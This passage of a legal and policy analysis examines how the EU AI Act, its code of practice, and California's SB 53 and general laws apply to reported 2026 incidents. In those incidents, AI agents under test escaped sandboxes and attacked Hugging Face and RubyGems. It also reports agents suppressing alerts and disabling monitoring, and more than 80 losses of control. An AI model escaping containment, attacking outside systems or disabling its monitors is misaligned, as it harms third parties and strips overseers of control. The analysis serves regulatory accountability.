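Failed attempts are another difficulty. The code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and it sets no deadline for reporting one on its own. If OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems and failed, the attempt might be a near miss.

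A near miss can still reach the AI Office in a report on a serious incident, because the code asks the company to include any connected patterns it has detected, such as data on near misses. If OpenAI had known in July that its agents had behaved similarly in May, the AI Office would have had good reason to expect this information in the later reports on Hugging Face. OpenAI might still have had grounds to leave it out, because the code refers to patterns found while monitoring a model after release, and these incidents may have involved unreleased models.

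A separate duty to report near misses would close this gap, but reporting every failed attempt would overwhelm a 36-person unit, because a large AI company may run millions of tests, many of them designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. A narrower rule could cover attempts against real outside systems, whether or not they succeeded.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

The companies may also have a broader defence, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

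The exemption is sensible because without it, a university or start-up experimenting with a model it might never release could face the same paperwork as a company with millions of customers. It also fits the Act's general approach, which is to regulate products sold in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based.

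But Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. These words would have little effect if nothing before release could count. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans made a similar argument to Bloomberg. They said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

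The code goes further than the Act's wording. Its signatories recognised that they should manage risks along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and promised to report serious incidents over the same period. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore find it hard to argue that testing falls outside what they signed. But a voluntary code cannot extend a statute, so these commitments do not settle what the law requires.

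The answer may also depend on whether the model had already been released. Suppose a company tests a new model in March, the model breaks into a hospital's computers, and the company releases it in June. On the narrow reading, the company had no duty under the Act in March, but on the wider one it should already have been assessing the risks of a model it planned to sell. If the company had instead released the model in January and was testing it again in March, it would find the exemption for testing before release much harder to invoke.

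This could matter for the Hugging Face case, since Stan reports that one of the two models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI might reply that the version tested differed from the one its customers used. The code partly addresses this by grouping a model's versions together for systemic risk assessment, including its most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

A model that a company never intends to sell is the hardest case. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model can be exempt if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An AI company could develop its most capable model, use it only for its own research and argue that the Act never applied. If that model attacked an outside organisation, the company would find it hard to maintain that its use was purely internal, but the harm would already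 have occurred.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty with guidance on how Article 55 applies before a model is released. A court would still have the final say, and a company facing a fine of several hundred million euros would have strong reason to seek a ruling.

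### From requests for information to possible proceedings

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, about a month after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Mätzler, it titled its letters "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the questions to Euractiv that week. The Commission asked companies how they kept people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after release. It did not send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules.

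In early September the Commission publicly warned AI developers about the industry's general attitude, urging them to take incident reporting seriously. This was its mildest step, but it came after the formal requests for evidence, so the Commission did not follow the order of the enforcement pyramid exactly.

For several weeks the Commission did not name the companies that had received requests. In October, Virkkunen told news agencies that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She suggested that some of the industry's talk about dangerous AI might be marketing, but said a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

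Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies over the hacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites the same report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has not published this assessment. If the report is accurate, this is the first known case in which the AI Office found voluntary cooperation insufficient, and the AI Office had said it would use its powers in that situation.

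Accounts differ on whether these were new requests. Stanciuc dates the requests about the hacks to October. But in a speech in Dublin that month, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. These were the same subjects as in August, so she may have been referring to the earlier letters.

By November, the Commission's questions had become more specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The location of the victims could affect the Commission's case, since the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market. That definition,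 which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, also counts foreseeable harm to public safety or security.

Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to go further. In an open letter described by Uuk, they urged EU leaders to support every available measure, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The requests for information have the same weakness. The threat of a fine for a misleading answer helps only if someone can tell that the answer is misleading, and the AI Office will learn mainly what the companies choose to include unless it also examines their models.

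On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". If proceedings begin in December, about five months will have passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, less time than passed between X's departure from the disinformation code and the case against it.

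Any fine over the hacks themselves would raise a further dispute, because the Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to fine AI providers on 2 August 2026. The Commission could argue that the duties already applied and that the companies knew enforcement was coming. The companies could answer that a new penalty should not apply to earlier conduct. Their replies to the Commission's requests do not raise this problem, because the companies sent those after the power took effect.

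## California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, while the European Commission was still questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, California sued the company over it. The state has had its own law on frontier AI safety since January. But the lawsuit relies on two older laws that apply to every kind of business, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance.

### What SB 53 requires

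California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, makes a company's own safety promises enforceable. The largest AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, which *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies must not make misleading statements about their compliance.

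SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk for companies. A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

In 2025, a week after xAI published its framework, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% for dishonesty on the MASK test, according to Model Republic, where the Midas Project publishes its findings. The framework's limit was 50%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model, and nobody had the power to decide whether it was right. Under the law, California has been able to ask a court to settle such a dispute since January 2026.

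Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Model Republic points out that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion, so even dozens of violations would cost it very little. By comparison, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

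Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

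California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a broader and stricter bill, before he signed SB 53 in September 2025. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Model Republic, thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, which is a respectable argument for leaving their content to companies. Model Republic agrees that legislators shouldn't write the standards but argues that companies shouldn't either. It favors the model of American accounting, in which an independent expert board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

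### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework at the time. The company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

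The Midas Project argued that some of those safeguards were missing. It read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High for cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safety report had clarified it. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex met the first condition but not the second. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether high cyber risk alone was enough to require the safeguards.

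OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks on its own. Several outside readers, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, found the framework unambiguous.

The Midas Project has the stronger argument about timing. OpenAI published its clarification in the same report it used to justify the release. It could have amended the framework first, explained why, and then released the same model with the same safeguards, and the state would have had little to object to under SB 53. X had a similar option under the Australian code. A law that enforces rules companies write for themselves therefore mostly catches companies that are careless about updating them.

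The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. It is not known to have taken action under SB 53 over the model. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models it used widely inside the company.

### The missing risk tiers

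In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company promised to assess each new model in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would have its own safety measures.

On 14 September Forlini reported the Midas Project's second allegation. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of the safety reports for these models contained a risk tier in any category. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

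OpenAI had evaluated the models, but under its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives Astra that framework's highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", which means the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been dealing with since July. The company told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

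This allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can search a safety report for a tier. OpenAI does not explain in its reply why the tiers are absent. It might still argue that it assigned them internally and never promised to include them in those reports. A court would then have to read the framework closely.

Even a clear win for the state would cost OpenAI little. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, or $12 million if it counted each of the four missing tiers as a separate violation for each release.

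Anthropic also has two frameworks. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Model Republic objects that the compliance document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safety measures to them. If that is right, the law encourages companies to write a thin framework for the regulator and keep their more demanding promises in voluntary documents that the regulator cannot enforce. OpenAI's case suggests that a company can have trouble following even the framework it wrote to comply with the law.

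### From the states' letter to the subpoena

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Thirteen days later, the attorneys general of 15 states, including Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California did not join the letter, which was the first joint response by American states.

They asked OpenAI to preserve its records on the incident and on similar ones, avoid punishing whistleblowers, and stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The first request had some force because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence. The third was only a request, since no court had ordered anything.

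The letter said that OpenAI may have violated "consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes", among other state and federal laws. It did not accuse the company of breaking a voluntary code or its own framework. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that six of the states that signed the letter were among eight that sued OpenAI on 14 October. But those lawsuits concern ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and other users, not the break-in.

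California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, adds that Bonta had another possible source of leverage in a binding agreement that OpenAI signed with him and other officials when it restructured in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. A company normally cannot rewrite such an agreement by itself, whereas it can rewrite its framework under SB 53.

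At the end of September, Bonta served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued about seven weeks later, less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

### What the complaint alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Barmann (2026) reports the same two claims in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

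SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, and the state could argue that a breach of SB 53 is an unlawful practice. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 prohibits.

According to the complaint, OpenAI misled its customers and the public by giving them these assurances:

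- it used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight;
- it tested models in secure environments, known as sandboxes, that were strong enough to stop them from getting out and causing damage.

The state, by contrast, says that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with its models, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state cites this as evidence that OpenAI's monitoring did not work.

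OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint does not give the severity of each case, so the figure could include many minor episodes and a few serious ones. The state blames OpenAI for this uncertainty, accusing it of answering the subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

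Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that OpenAI reported in October that its own models, working as agents inside the company, had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This may be closer to what SB 53 requires companies to report than the Hugging Face attack is, because it happened in use and not in a test. Whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on whether the agents were deceiving the company and how much they increased the risk of a catastrophe. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

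Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct.

### OpenAI's defence and its request for a stronger law

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the state's complaint about the subpoenas.

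Some evidence supports his first point. Anthropic and Google have disclosed break-ins by their models. Four days before Bonta's suit, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several of these companies were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar losses of control. But even if competitors had the same problem, OpenAI's statements about its own sandboxes could still be false.

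OpenAI also explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it reduced the models' usual safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". A test with the safeguards on may show only how well they work, not what the model could do if someone removed them. OpenAI adds that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. These points answer the complaint about missing safeguards well but the complaint about containment poorly, because a laboratory that turns off a model's safeguards depends more on the sandbox.

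The company had meanwhile asked for tougher regulation. On 22 August, a month after its disclosure, it called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). IT之家's *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026) reports that the amended law could require companies to monitor frontier models for signs of a serious incident during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity at every stage of development. It also reports that OpenAI wanted states to adopt compatible rules that could become the basis for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

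OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), so its request to strengthen the law was a change of position. The company may have learned from the incident, but it also had commercial reasons to want a stronger law. It was already paying for better monitoring, which adds about 20% to its computing costs according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and a stronger law would make its competitors pay too.

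Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI published another account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers sandboxes, monitoring and incident response. Such documents help outsiders judge the company and give the Attorney General more public statements to compare with its conduct.

### Why the state used older laws

SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The attack killed nobody and is not known to have caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. The state could have argued that the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, but OpenAI could have replied that the agents did so during a test. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, thinks the state was wrong to settle for a narrower law than SB 1047.

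Bonta could still have sued over the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards or the missing risk tiers. But those cases would have been about the wording of OpenAI's documents, and winning would not have required the company to change how it tests its models, whereas the older laws offer more.

| Law | What the state has to prove | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company broke its own framework, misdescribed its compliance or failed to publish or report something the law requires | Up to $1 million per violation |
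| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | An injunction, repayment of money, and up to $2,500 per violation |
| Public nuisance | Conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares | An order to end the nuisance |

The $2,500 limit per violation is lower than SB 53's $1 million, but the number of violations can be much higher. If a court treated a misleading statement sent to 100,000 customers as 100,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. Judges have a lot of discretion over how to count violations, as the Google cookie case also showed, so any actual penalty could be well below that maximum.

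General laws may also be safer politically. Model Republic reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. An override would directly threaten SB 53, but it would be less likely to affect rules on deception and nuisance that apply equally to a car dealer or a chemical plant.

Another advantage of the nuisance claim is that it does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything. A company that had never mentioned its sandboxes could still endanger the public by running unsafe tests. The claim is one of the few legal tools used against AI companies so far that could apply to a developer that had signed no voluntary code, published no framework and made no public statements about safety.

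### What a court would have to decide

To judge deception, a court would have to separate firm claims from vague ones. Whether safeguards are "appropriate" is a matter of opinion, and OpenAI could say it believed its safeguards were appropriate at the time. A claim of constant oversight is easier to test, because OpenAI has said it did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until the victim told it. Much will depend on the exact wording and date of each statement, and on whether it was likely to mislead its readers. OpenAI may argue that people choose ChatGPT for what it does, without considering how the company tests unreleased models.

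The nuisance claim is more novel. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a few identifiable organisations, which can sue for themselves, and that the danger to everyone else is hypothetical. The state answers that the same failure could next affect "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions", as Barmann quotes from an NPR report on the complaint. The 80 losses of control support that argument if many reached outside systems, but weaken it if most were harmless. A judge would therefore need the incident records that the state says OpenAI has withheld.

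A court that found for the state would then have to decide what safe testing requires, a standard that SB 53 leaves to each company. The judge could order OpenAI to disconnect its test environments from the internet, but agents have already escaped from one that was supposed to be isolated. An order to follow OpenAI's own policies would be easier to write, but the company would still set the standard, as it does under SB 53, unless the order also stopped it from changing those policies. A more practical option may be to require independent assessments, as the FTC's settlements with Google and Facebook did for 20 years, but assessors would also need a standard.

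The profits would be hard to calculate too. The July attack took place during a test that earned no money directly, and one of the two models was not yet on sale. The state would have to show how much OpenAI gained by testing less carefully. It could estimate what proper containment would have cost or how long it would have delayed the models' release.
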